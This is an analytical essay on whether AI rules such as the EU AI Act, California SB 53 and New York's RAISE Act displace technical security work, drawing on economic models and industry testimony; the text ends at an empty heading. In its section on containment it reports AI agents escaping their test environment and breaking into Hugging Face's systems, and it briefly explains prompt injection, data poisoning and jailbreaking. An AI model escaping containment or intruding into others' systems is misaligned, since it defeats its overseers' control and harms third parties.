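# Does AI regulation crowd out technical AI security? The arguments, the evidence and the policy designs

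## What crowding out would mean, and what AI rules now require

The European Union's AI Act regulates frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and California and New York have passed narrower laws. These laws are partly meant to improve security, because someone who steals or misuses a model could mount a large cyberattack or get expert help with a biological weapon. Critics argue that such laws can weaken security, because few people know how to secure an AI system and proving compliance takes up those people's time. Supporters answer that companies protect their models too little until the law makes them do more, since much of the harm from a failure falls on others. A third group expects either result, depending on how legislators write the rules and which companies they cover.

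### Security work and compliance work

Technical AI security is engineering that protects AI systems and limits the harm they can do. Much of it concerns the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Engineers can encrypt stored weights and set an alert for when they are copied to an unknown device. To limit misuse, a team might train the model to refuse requests for help with growing a pathogen. Manipulation requires other defences because the user may not be the attacker. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI assistant will later read. A developer might respond by preventing the assistant from sending files once it has opened a stranger's message. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists indirect prompt injection and data poisoning,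 the planting of harmful examples in training data, among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software.

Monitoring means watching systems in use, for example with software that flags an account sending thousands of near-identical questions about one software flaw. Patching is the routine fixing of known security flaws in the servers that run the model. Containment keeps a model inside the environment its developers chose, usually a sandbox, which is an isolated computer with restricted outside connections. In a case that came to light in July 2026, containment failed, and AI agents developed by OpenAI left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (2026) describes the investigations that followed, including a demand from 15 state attorneys general that OpenAI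 preserve its records.

Compliance work is whatever a company does to meet a rule or to show that it has met it, such as drafting a policy, keeping records or answering a regulator's letter. The same hours can count as both compliance and security work. In a penetration test, for example, a company hires specialists to break into its own network. The company becomes safer if its engineers fix the weaknesses found, and the test is also evidence of compliance if the report goes to a regulator. Outside security reviews can serve both purposes under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code, developers obtain these reviews where their own expertise falls short and give the available reports to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models.

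Keeping records can itself improve security. The chapter calls for a register of every device that holds a copy of unreleased weights, and a company without that list can hardly know what to guard. The hours a company records as compliance are therefore a poor measure of how much time it has taken away from security work.

### The comparison with a world without the rule

Crowding out means that a rule has caused a fall in security effort, or in the protection that effort yields. The right comparison is with what would have happened without the rule, because a comparison with last year's figures can't separate the rule's effect from other changes. Suppose a company has 40 security engineers. After a law takes effect, the team grows to 50, but five of them now write reports full time, which leaves 45 doing security work. If the company would have grown the team to 50 anyway, because its revenue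 had doubled and thieves were taking more interest in it, the law has reduced the number doing security work by five. If the team would otherwise have stayed at 40, the law has increased that number by five.

Some of the paperwork belongs in the baseline too. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both contain a finding that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's, is a developer's public policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it applies. If a company already publishes a framework, a law requiring one adds only the burden of any new requirements, which may be extra detail, legal review and deadlines. By the same reasoning, the law should get no credit for a safeguard that the company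 had already planned.

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the rule. They can estimate it by studying similar companies that the rule does not cover, but there are few of those in frontier AI. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

### Where displacement could happen

The most familiar version of crowding out happens inside a company, when managers move money or staff from security to compliance. This is most plausible in the short run, while the number of experts is fixed and compliance work has a legal deadline that security work lacks. Incident reporting is the clearest example, since the people who understand a break-in are also the people trying to end it. Under the EU chapter, a developer has five days to file a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious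 cybersecurity breach. The root-cause analysis can wait for later reports, which eases the conflict somewhat. Given more time, a company can hire more experts, and the cost may then fall on profits or product development instead of security.

Attention can also shift while the budget stays the same. A rule that names certain risks gives managers a reason to focus on them over risks that nobody checks. The EU chapter names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also identify other risks themselves. A shift towards the named risks is a gain if they are the gravest, and counts as crowding out only if the neglected risk mattered more.

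Displacement along the supply chain is harder to see from any one company's accounts. A downstream firm that adapts a provider's general-purpose model for a particular use may drop its own checks because it believes the regulated provider has dealt with the problem. For example, a bank building an assistant for its customers might skip its tests for prompt injection, even though the provider cannot know which accounts and tools the bank has connected. The EU chapter binds model providers and directs them to consider how others will use a model, but it does not cover the finished systems. In this case, the provider's security effort could rise while the bank's customers became less safe.

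Finally, governments may put effort into rules instead of security research. They hire from the same small pool of specialists as the companies. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In a statement that accompanies the European Commission's chapter, the experts who led the drafting asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They cited as a model the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce and had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also observed that, because of constant urgent deadlines, nobody at the AI Office had the job of tracking the frontier of AI development.

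That last remark is testimony that regulatory duties crowd out technical work, but it comes from people who wanted a larger regulator, and it doesn't show whether Brussels would have paid for security research without the Act. A government can also regulate AI and fund research at the same time. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York's governor has launched an AI research centre with $55 million in funding, though its research may not be about security.

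### Why spending and protection can part ways

A company can increase its security budget and still become less able to stop attacks, partly because an attacker needs only one way in. In a hypothetical case, a gang would have to spend €5 million to steal a model's weights by defeating the encryption, but only €300,000 to bribe an administrator. If the company doubled its encryption budget, the theft would still cost €300,000. If it also cut back on vetting staff, the theft would cost less, even though total security spending had risen.

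The threat may also grow faster than the budget. Dempsey points to the recognition in 2026 that AI models have an unprecedented ability to find and exploit flaws that people had overlooked. A company that spends a tenth more on defence can still become less secure if attacks have become far cheaper. That decline would have happened without any AI rule, but anyone who looked only at spending would miss it.

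Oversight can itself create security risks. People who test a model for dangerous capabilities need deep access to it, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. The EU chapter states that such access can endanger the model's security and calls for developers to protect the evaluations accordingly. A detailed description of a model's architecture, kept ready for a regulator, would also be valuable to a thief.

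The chapter's glossary describes an attacker against which protection can be judged. It is a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. The group has major attack infrastructure of its own but no existing access to the target. Signatories must set a security goal that covers at least such outsiders, and insiders too. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, can try to find out whether the group would succeed, which counting policies, audits or spending cannot show. One weakness of this benchmark is that €1 million buys a more dangerous attack as AI tools improve.

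### What the rules demand on security

Legislators can require a safeguard or a document that describes one, and the EU requires both. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for the providers it covers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026).

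Providers need not follow the Code of Practice and may show compliance by other suitable means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For those who sign, two of the ten commitments in the Safety and Security chapter directly require safeguards. Commitment 5 requires protections against misuse that hold up under jailbreaking, the use of prompts crafted to get round a model's refusals. Commitment 6 covers theft and unauthorised access, and its appendix lists strong encryption of unreleased weights, multi-factor authentication, regular patching, background checks, sandboxes that stop a model from copying itself out, and frequent red-teaming. A company may replace most of these with other measures that achieve the same objective, but must justify the change. A model less capable than one that anybody can download is exempt, presumably because a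 thief would gain little from it. Under Commitment 4, a developer may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

Four other commitments mainly produce documents. Signatories write a safety framework (Commitment 1), send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of its release (7), report serious incidents (9) and keep further records, some of them for at least ten years (10). The model report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and companies generally have to update it every six months for their most capable models. To limit duplication, a company may refer to reports it has already filed and need not repeat assessments that still hold.

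California's SB 53 does not require a particular level of security. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights. The law therefore requires safeguards only indirectly, by holding the company to what it promises, and a company can comply by making modest promises and keeping them. The remaining duties are to produce documents: a transparency report with each new model, regular summaries of the risks from the company's internal use of its models, and incident reports. A developer can include the transparency report in the system card, the technical description that companies commonly publish with a model.

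New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern but is not yet in force. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, and the state attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November 2026. A developer's framework must describe its practices "in detail", and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks it. Developers must also file a statement of their owners and contacts and pay a share of the supervising office's costs.

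The Act's original 2025 text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, was stronger. It required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". In 2026 the legislature repealed that version and replaced it with one closer to California's. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, and Congress is considering bills but has passed none. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

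| | EU AI Act, with the Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Main threshold | Training compute above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations; most duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
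| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The rules differ in what counts as an incident. Under both state laws, the theft of model weights is a reportable incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU chapter treats the theft itself as a serious breach. If a developer's weights were stolen and no one was hurt, it would have five days to inform the AI Office but might not have to report anything to California or New York.

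## The case that compliance displaces security work

Critics of heavy regulation believe that compliance takes time away from security work all year round, and that the conflict between reporting a break-in and ending it is only the most visible example. Most of their evidence comes from banks, electricity companies and software suppliers, which have dealt with security rules for far longer than AI developers have.

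### From scarce specialists to a checked minimum

The argument depends on security engineers being scarce. A company that could hire as many as it needed would spend money on compliance without losing any protection. AI companies seem to be short of specialists' time. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers of dangerous capabilities now get only days with a model before its release, down from weeks. The pressures on them include faster releases and the rising cost of computing power for large tests. These pressures would exist without regulation, but they leave little spare capacity for new paperwork.

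Overlapping rules can then make a company prove the same thing several times. *Statement of Scott I. Aaronson* (Aaronson, 2025), made on behalf of US electricity companies, cites a government count of 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. One electricity company expected to file about 65,000 reports by 2033 under a single proposed rule. The agency that proposed the rule expected just over 200,000 from all companies combined, so the two estimates are unlikely to both be right.

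Banks face similar repetition when regulators examine their security. In *Testimony of Pat Warren*, Warren (2024) told a House subcommittee that banks could reuse only 30% of their examination documents because regulators differ slightly in what they ask and when. Warren spoke for the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. Preparing a second version of a document takes hours and doesn't make the bank any safer.

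Compliance work and security work tend to fall to the same people. Warren explained that the regulators' requests often go to the same technical staff because they concern the same activities within a bank. At Aaronson's hearing, Ari Schwartz, who represented a coalition of security vendors, gave the example of mapping exercises, in which a company records which of its controls satisfies which rule. Companies have to keep updating these maps as the rules change, with help from their security leaders, which Schwartz called "simply not a good use of limited security resources".

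Critics also expect companies to aim for no more than the minimum that a regulator checks. After a break-in, a manager who passed an audit can show it to the board, while one who spent the money on a threat outside the checklist may have nothing to show. Several industries raised this worry in a 2023 White House public consultation. In the Office of the National Cyber Director's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024), two associations of public power utilities warn that a company can comply and still be open to attack if its defences don't extend to its most critical assets. An AI developer could likewise encrypt its model weights and pass a review without examining a new way for a model to escape its sandbox.

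So far, AI developers face much less duplication than banks do. Warren counted eight incident-reporting requirements for banks, and more have followed. A frontier developer will face three or four once New York's act takes effect.

### When a regulator can measure only part of the work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) formalizes this worry with a model of an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The paper begins with proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

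In the model, a reward for one task makes the worker do more of it. If the tasks draw on the same limited attention, the reward also makes the other task costlier to do. Suppose the employer can measure task 1 exactly and task 2 not at all. The best reward for each unit of task 1 is then:

reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are how much a little more work on task 1 and task 2 is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how much harder more work on one task makes further work on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which task 2 gets harder as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer should pay less for task 1 than it is worth. If task 2 matters enough, the employer should pay nothing for task 1 or even penalize it.

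Holmstrom and Milgrom give an extreme case of this, in which a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's care. They assume that work done without care is worthless, that care and punctuality compete for the builder's attention, and that the builder will do some work willingly for a fixed fee. Any bonus for punctuality then shifts all the builder's attention away from care, so the best contract has no bonus.

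Critics of regulation compare a regulator that fines companies to an employer that pays bonuses for measurable work, which can lead employees to neglect the rest. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company encrypts stored model weights, but can hardly measure how well an engineer follows up a suspicious login. The comparison is loose because the company has its own reasons to prevent theft, whatever the regulator measures.

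An invented example shows how much depends on the budget. A security team has 100 hours to divide between work the regulator measures (m hours) and work it doesn't (u hours). Security equals √m + √u, so each extra hour on either kind of work adds less security than the one before.

| | Measured hours (m) | Unmeasured hours (u) | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, 100 hours | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
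| Rule requires m = 80, no new hours | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| Same rule, 7 extra hours | 80 | 27 | 14.1 |
| Same rule, 20 extra hours | 80 | 40 | 15.3 |
| No rule, 120 hours | 60 | 60 | 15.5 |

With no new hours, the rule lowers security by about 5%. Roughly seven extra hours make up the loss, and 20 leave the company better protected than before. The last row applies if the team would have gained those 20 hours anyway. Security then rises after the rule takes effect, but is slightly lower than it would have been without the rule.

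The example assumes that every measured hour is useful. If 20 of the 80 hours go on duplicate reports that protect nothing, security falls to 12.2 (√60 + √20), and the team needs about 21 extra hours to get back to where it started. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) models such effort, which economists call "window dressing". In that model, a rating body that cares about overall welfare may do best to withhold some of what it knows, which changes how rewarding window dressing is compared with productive work.

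The model has no displacement when the two kinds of work help each other. C₁₂ is then negative, and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly. The device register that the EU chapter calls for is one example, since an auditor can check it easily and engineers need it anyway. The displacement argument is therefore much stronger against repeated reports than against inventories. It also assumes that the team had already found the best split of its hours. If a team spent only 20 of its 100 hours on the measured work, a rule requiring 50 would raise its security from 13.4 to 14.1.

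Companies can also limit the displacement themselves by dividing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and large banks do something similar. The financial sector's coordinating council told the Office of the National Cyber Director that the most closely supervised firms employ large numbers of people solely to prepare for examinations and deal with the results. The council was complaining, but if those employees are additional staff, they protect the security team's time. AI developers may find this division harder, because the person who can explain a new safeguard to a regulator is often the one who built it.

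### How much time compliance takes

The same council reported that many chief information security officers, the executives in charge of a company's security, spend between 30% and more than 50% of their time on regulatory compliance. Warren reported that security teams at several large banks spent more than 70% of their time on it. The average across industries appears to be lower. Sophos' *Is compliance complexity outpacing IT capacity?* puts it at 39% for IT and security teams, based on a survey of 5,000 managers in 17 countries in early 2026. Sophos, which commissioned the survey, sells security products and services and suggests that companies consider outside specialists to help with compliance.

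Warren attributed the 70% figure to "several firms" in a survey of large institutions and did not give an average for the rest. MeriTalk's news report of the hearing presented it as the figure for security teams across the finance sector. If, for example, three banks out of 30 gave that answer, the average could be far lower.

Most of this evidence comes from companies describing a burden they would like to reduce. The White House had asked specifically about conflicting and redundant rules, so it was likely to hear about them, and its summary states that the views are the respondents' own. *Decoding Organizations' Responses to U.S. Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Efforts with Data Science* (Chang, Fatima and Wong, 2024) also found complaints that checklists divert resources from real threats, but it analysed the same 86 responses, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds that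 smaller organisations may lack the resources to answer such consultations, so the responses could understate the burden on those least able to bear it.

Two sources had less reason to exaggerate. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets security standards for the power grid, warned the White House that duplicated requirements could divert resources from security to paperwork. Nick Leiserson, the White House official in charge of the consultation, told a Senate committee that duplicative or contradictory rules "drain investment away from improvements in actual cybersecurity" (*Testimony of Nick Leiserson*, 2024). Leiserson also argued for mandatory minimum requirements, so the complaint was about duplication, which regulators could reduce by harmonising their rules, rather than about regulation itself.

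Sophos' figure also includes some real security work. Sophos counts "implementing required controls" as a compliance activity, so an engineer who introduces multi-factor authentication to meet a standard adds to the 39%. The standards in its survey include ISO 27001 and the US government's Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies adopt without being legally required to. Even if all the hours were paperwork, the figures would not show how staff would otherwise have spent them.

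According to the White House summary, many respondents asserted that the cost of complying with several sets of rules for the same risk had reduced net spending on their security programmes. Without budgets from similar companies that the rules did not cover, nobody can tell whether they were right.

According to Warren's testimony, several banks paused or slowed new projects, or their preparations for threats from AI and quantum computing, until they had fixed the problems that examiners had found. Other banks kept to their schedules, but their staff worked exceptionally long hours, and in many cases experts burned out or left. Overtime can supply the extra hours in the example above for a while, at the risk of a smaller team later. Whether the delays made the banks less safe depends on what the examiners had found, because patching a server is probably more urgent than preparing for quantum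 computers, but reformatting a policy document isn't.

The Texas Bankers Association's *Survey shows more banks preparing for cyber attacks with AI rise* (2026) reports that 92% of the bank leaders in a KPMG survey were increasing their spending on cyber risk. The row with no new hours therefore seems too pessimistic for banks. But the survey doesn't show that regulation caused the increase, since 76% of the leaders also reported more attacks, which could explain it on their own. A bank with many vacancies also can't turn money into expert hours immediately.

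Removing a rule would not necessarily return the time spent on compliance to security either. One bank's chief risk officer told the consultancy EY (2026) that regulatory matters used to take up risk meetings, which now dealt with strategy and "how to grow the business". This is a single comment, but it points to a gap in the argument, since managers who neglected unmeasured security work under a rule may keep neglecting it after the rule is removed.

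### Who makes the argument about AI

The US government has acted on the displacement argument for software in general, though not for AI in particular. On 23 January 2026, the White House budget office (OMB) withdrew a rule that required federal agencies to get a statement from each software supplier that it followed certain secure development practices, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). OMB wrote in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) that the old policy had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", diverted agencies from developing checks suited to their own needs, and neglected the threat from insecure hardware. If so, the rule displaced effort inside government as well as among suppliers.

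Part of the software industry disagreed. Writing for SAFECode, an industry group on secure software, Lipner argues in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the requirement was not especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly already follow the practices and have records to show it. SAFECode's main concern was that the government had required too few of the recommended practices. If Lipner is right, most of the extra work fell on suppliers whose security needed improvement.

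Critics of AI regulation often argue that it slows innovation, but rarely that it weakens security. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, complains in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) that fines and compliance costs abroad "divert billions in engineering capacity" from American firms. Some of those engineers may work on security, but ITIF is worried that China will win the competition in AI. An article in Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether laws limited to companies with large revenues spare them the burden. Such laws could burden start-ups and harm competition without causing any frontier developer to guard its weights less carefully.

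*Scaling AI Regulation*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects that the EU AI Act makes developers prove compliance but doesn't make them fund safety research, such as work on understanding what happens inside a model. This describes a missed opportunity rather than displacement, since the Act could fail to increase such research without reducing it. The post also says that the required documents differ little from what Anthropic and OpenAI already produce. If so, complying would take those companies few extra hours.

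Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made something like the displacement argument. In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, he warned that overly prescriptive laws could make companies spend time on requirements that do nothing for safety, which he called "safety theater". That wasted time reduces security only if the people doing the compliance work would otherwise have worked on security, which is plausible where a law demands tests that only safety specialists can run.

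Amodei returned to the point in June, in *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026). He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the most serious risks would take or how best to test for them. Early legislation might therefore have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the main dangers, and Anthropic favoured laws that only required companies to disclose their practices.

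Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for stricter rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), which covered the essay on 10 June, reports that he calls for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" and compares it to the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs. He earlier objected to detailed rules written before anyone knew which tests mattered, and that objection weakens as testers learn which ones do.

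## The case that companies secure too little until rules make them

Supporters of binding rules think companies budget too little for security, because they base the budget on their own losses and ignore most of the losses to others. People who argue that rules displace security work take that budget as given and look at how a rule divides it. If the supporters are right, a rule can make systems safer even if some effort is wasted on paperwork.

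### Why a company may spend too little

If a criminal group steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals, the developer loses some of its lead over competitors and perhaps some customers, but most of the harm falls on the hospitals and their patients. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and a company that considers only its own interests has no reason to pay to prevent it. The problem is probably worst for misuse. A developer has a strong commercial reason to guard weights that a rival could use, but it may lose very little if a paying customer uses its model to help grow a pathogen, unless the story becomes public.

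Developers can't easily charge more for good security, because customers can't see it. A bank choosing an AI model can compare prices and test the answers within days, but it can't observe how each developer stores its weights or how quickly it patches its servers. Even if it could, the bank might not pay extra, because the theft of a developer's weights doesn't necessarily harm the bank.

Competition also discourages developers from delaying a release to improve security. Suppose two developers would each spend two months strengthening their safeguards before a release if the other did the same. Either would lose customers by waiting alone, so both release early. A law that binds both removes this disadvantage, which may be one reason some developers ask for regulation.

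Targeted theft can instead encourage developers to spend more on security. If a thief would accept any leading model's weights and picks the easiest target, a developer that improves its defences partly pushes the thief towards a rival. Each developer then has a reason to be better protected than the others, and together they may spend more than is best for them as a group.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

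Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend if it counts only its own losses. An attack succeeds with probability v if the company spends nothing extra on security. Spending an amount z lowers that probability to S(z), though each further dollar lowers it by less. L is what the company would lose in a breach, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. The company then chooses z to maximise:

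net benefit = (v − S(z)) × L − z

The first term is the expected loss that the spending prevents, and the second is the amount spent. The company should stop spending when another dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss.

For example, suppose an attack is certain and a company that spends z million dollars on security has a breach probability of 0.5/(z + 1). The first million halves the probability from 50% to 25%, and the second lowers it to about 17%. A company that would lose $10 million in a breach should spend until 5/(z + 1)² = 1, which gives z = √5 − 1, or about $1.24 million. If the loss to everyone, including the company, is $40 million, the condition becomes 20/(z + 1)² = 1 and the right amount rises to √20 − 1, or about $3.47 million. The breach probability is then half what it would be if the company spent $1.24 million.

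| $ million | Security spend | Breach probability | Expected loss to company | Expected loss to others | Spend plus all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| Best for a company that also loses sales through delay | 0.58 | 32% | 3.2 | 9.5 | 13.2 |
| Best for the company | 1.24 | 22% | 2.2 | 6.7 | 10.2 |
| Best for everyone | 3.47 | 11% | 1.1 | 3.4 | 7.9 |
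| Rule requires $10 million | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 11.8 |

Raising the company's security spending from $1.24 million to $3.47 million would save other people about $3.4 million in expected losses. But it would leave the company $1.1 million worse off, so the company won't do it voluntarily.

Gordon and Loeb leave out the advantage of being first to market. The second row of the table adds it by assuming that each $1 million spent on security also costs the company $1 million in sales, because the work delays the product. The company then spends only $0.58 million. If the lost sales go to a rival, society loses little from the delay, and the right amount to spend is still about $3.47 million.

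The company spends only about a third of the right amount, so supporters of rules can argue that there is little voluntary spending to crowd out. But the first dollars reduce the risk most. The voluntary $1.24 million lowers the breach probability by 28 percentage points, while the missing $2.24 million would lower it by only another 11. A rule that displaced the voluntary spending without replacing it would do more damage than the original shortfall.

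In the model, a fixed bill for paperwork wouldn't displace security spending, because it doesn't change what the next dollar of security is worth. The company would pay the bill and still spend $1.24 million on protection. Displacement could happen only if the company faced a limit that the model leaves out, such as a fixed number of specialists.

In the model's best-known result, Gordon and Loeb prove that, for two broad families of breach function, the best spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing extra. In the example, the company's $1.24 million is about 25% of its $5 million expected loss. The Smith School of Business (2007) at the University of Maryland, where Gordon and Loeb worked, presents 37% as a general limit on worthwhile spending, although Gordon and Loeb had left open whether it holds for all breach functions. For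 some functions outside the two families, the best spend can come close to the whole expected loss.

Companies spend too little because they leave other people's losses out of the calculation. The ceiling isn't evidence of this shortfall, since it also applies when everyone's losses are counted. The socially right spending of $3.47 million is only 17% of the $20 million that everyone together would expect to lose.

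In the second family of functions, a company may be right to spend nothing on protecting a very exposed asset, because a little protection hardly helps. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of success and would cost the company $400,000. With the productivity of spending that Gordon and Loeb use in their illustration, the company should spend nothing extra, so a rule would have no voluntary spending to displace. If the total loss to the company and everyone else were $1.6 million, the right amount to spend would be about $470,000, which would cut the chance of success to 28%.

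Gordon and Loeb did not intend the model for catastrophic losses or the protection of national assets, the main concerns of AI laws. They note that a more cautious decision-maker would spend more. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so the prospect of a disaster ten times larger may not make it much more careful. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015) modifies the model to examine how harm to outsiders changes the maximum a company should spend from society's point of view.

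Evidence that companies actually underspend is harder to find. Gordon and Loeb cite a survey in which 91% of respondents had detected a security breach within a year, with losses averaging more than $2 million among those that gave an estimate. They conclude that many companies apparently invest too little. But even the right level of spending leaves some risk of a breach, 11% in the example, so a count of breaches can't show whether companies spend too little.

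### How staff use the law to win budgets

Employees who work on AI risks often report that they have too little time and money, and that the law helps them get more. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in AI companies and other businesses. "Responsible AI" includes fairness, transparency, privacy, security and safety. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff describe small teams, evaluations that must fit product timetables, and resistance from managers when the work would delay a launch.

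Staff who want more support for their work often point to the law and present the work as a condition of selling in a regulated market. This argument is especially persuasive in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Laws can help these staff even before taking effect, so a comparison of budgets before and after a law's start date could miss part of its effect.

Deng and colleagues cite six studies for the claim that regulation leads to investment. Of the 161 studies they reviewed, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show that employees invoke the law and think it works, but they are much weaker evidence of how much a budget grew or whether the money came from other security work. Budget data, such as Europe's survey of security spending, are more useful for those questions.

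One of the six studies, on AI in human resources, also provides less encouraging evidence about legal pressure. In fields that already had privacy and discrimination laws, this pressure often led organisations to make fairness testing a formal requirement, but they rarely provided the expert staff to do it, and testing did not become routine.

Four of the reviewed studies compared how practitioners rank different concerns, and privacy consistently came first. Deng and colleagues connect this with existing privacy laws. The ranking suggests that rules attract attention, as supporters of regulation hope, but it also fits the worry that managers neglect risks the law doesn't name.

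Most of the research covers older kinds of machine learning, and the review calls for studies of frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A security team at one of these companies may need less support from the law than a fairness team does, because a break-in hurts the company directly. Staff who work to prevent misuse may be in a weaker position, since most of the harm they prevent would fall on outsiders.

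### The national-security argument for rules

Abiri, a law professor, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that relaxing AI rules makes countries less secure. Abiri is responding to some American politicians and AI companies, who say regulation slows US developers and so helps China. According to Abiri, their argument assumes that a faster country will gain a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away.

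Abiri disputes the first assumption, pointing out that the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one in a public chatbot ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Capabilities spread through published models, researchers who change jobs, and leaks such as that of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. Abiri argues that if a lead lasts only months, it doesn't justify giving up safeguards.

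On the second, Abiri gives examples of oversight that became quicker. The US drug regulator's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules slow companies down, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The law raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks bearing a disproportionate share. These examples are about speed and cost, and don't show whether regulated companies protected their systems better.

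The third assumption bears most directly on security, and Abiri considers it over three periods. In the near term, the main threats are disinformation and cyberattacks. Abiri concentrates on disinformation and argues that defences such as labels recording an image's origin depend on legal requirements, because companies that create or spread fakes suffer almost none of the harm. Within one to three years, AI might help people make biological weapons. A developer rewarded for speed has less reason to test for such misuse, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. In the longer term, a developer might release a system that no one can control or correct.

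Much of this is the externality argument applied to countries. Each government that relaxes its rules to get ahead exposes others to the resulting risks and encourages them to relax theirs. Abiri therefore wants international coordination as well as domestic rules. The evidence that capabilities spread within months makes coordination more urgent, because one country's safeguards would protect it for only a limited time.

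Abiri argues against people who want fewer rules in order to win a race. The displacement argument doesn't depend on that race, because a reporting duty could take up a security team's time even if racing is dangerous. Abiri agrees that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. But rivals can catch up by stealing weights, so even a government that cares only about its lead has a reason to make developers protect them.

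### Liability, insurance and reputation

A government can make a company pay for more of the harm without telling it how to protect itself. If the company in the example expected a court to make it pay for the $30 million loss to others, it would spend $3.47 million without any security rule, and it could put the money where its engineers thought best. In practice, victims would have to prove that an attacker had used the stolen model, and the company might go bankrupt before paying them all. If it expected to pay for only half of the harm to others, it would spend $2.54 million, leaving a breach probability of 14%.

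Insurers might also reward good security. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) quotes the US Department of Homeland Security's hope that insurers would base premiums on how well a company protects itself. But an insurer considers only the losses it has agreed to cover, and may find a company's security almost as hard to judge as customers do.

Reputation and commercial interest already give companies some reason to invest in security, since the major developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them. But a theft damages a company's reputation only if people hear about it. A developer may prefer to keep quiet about stolen weights, and the California and New York laws usually allow this. The law may have to require disclosure before concern for reputation can lead companies to protect their weights better.

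### How much a rule should require

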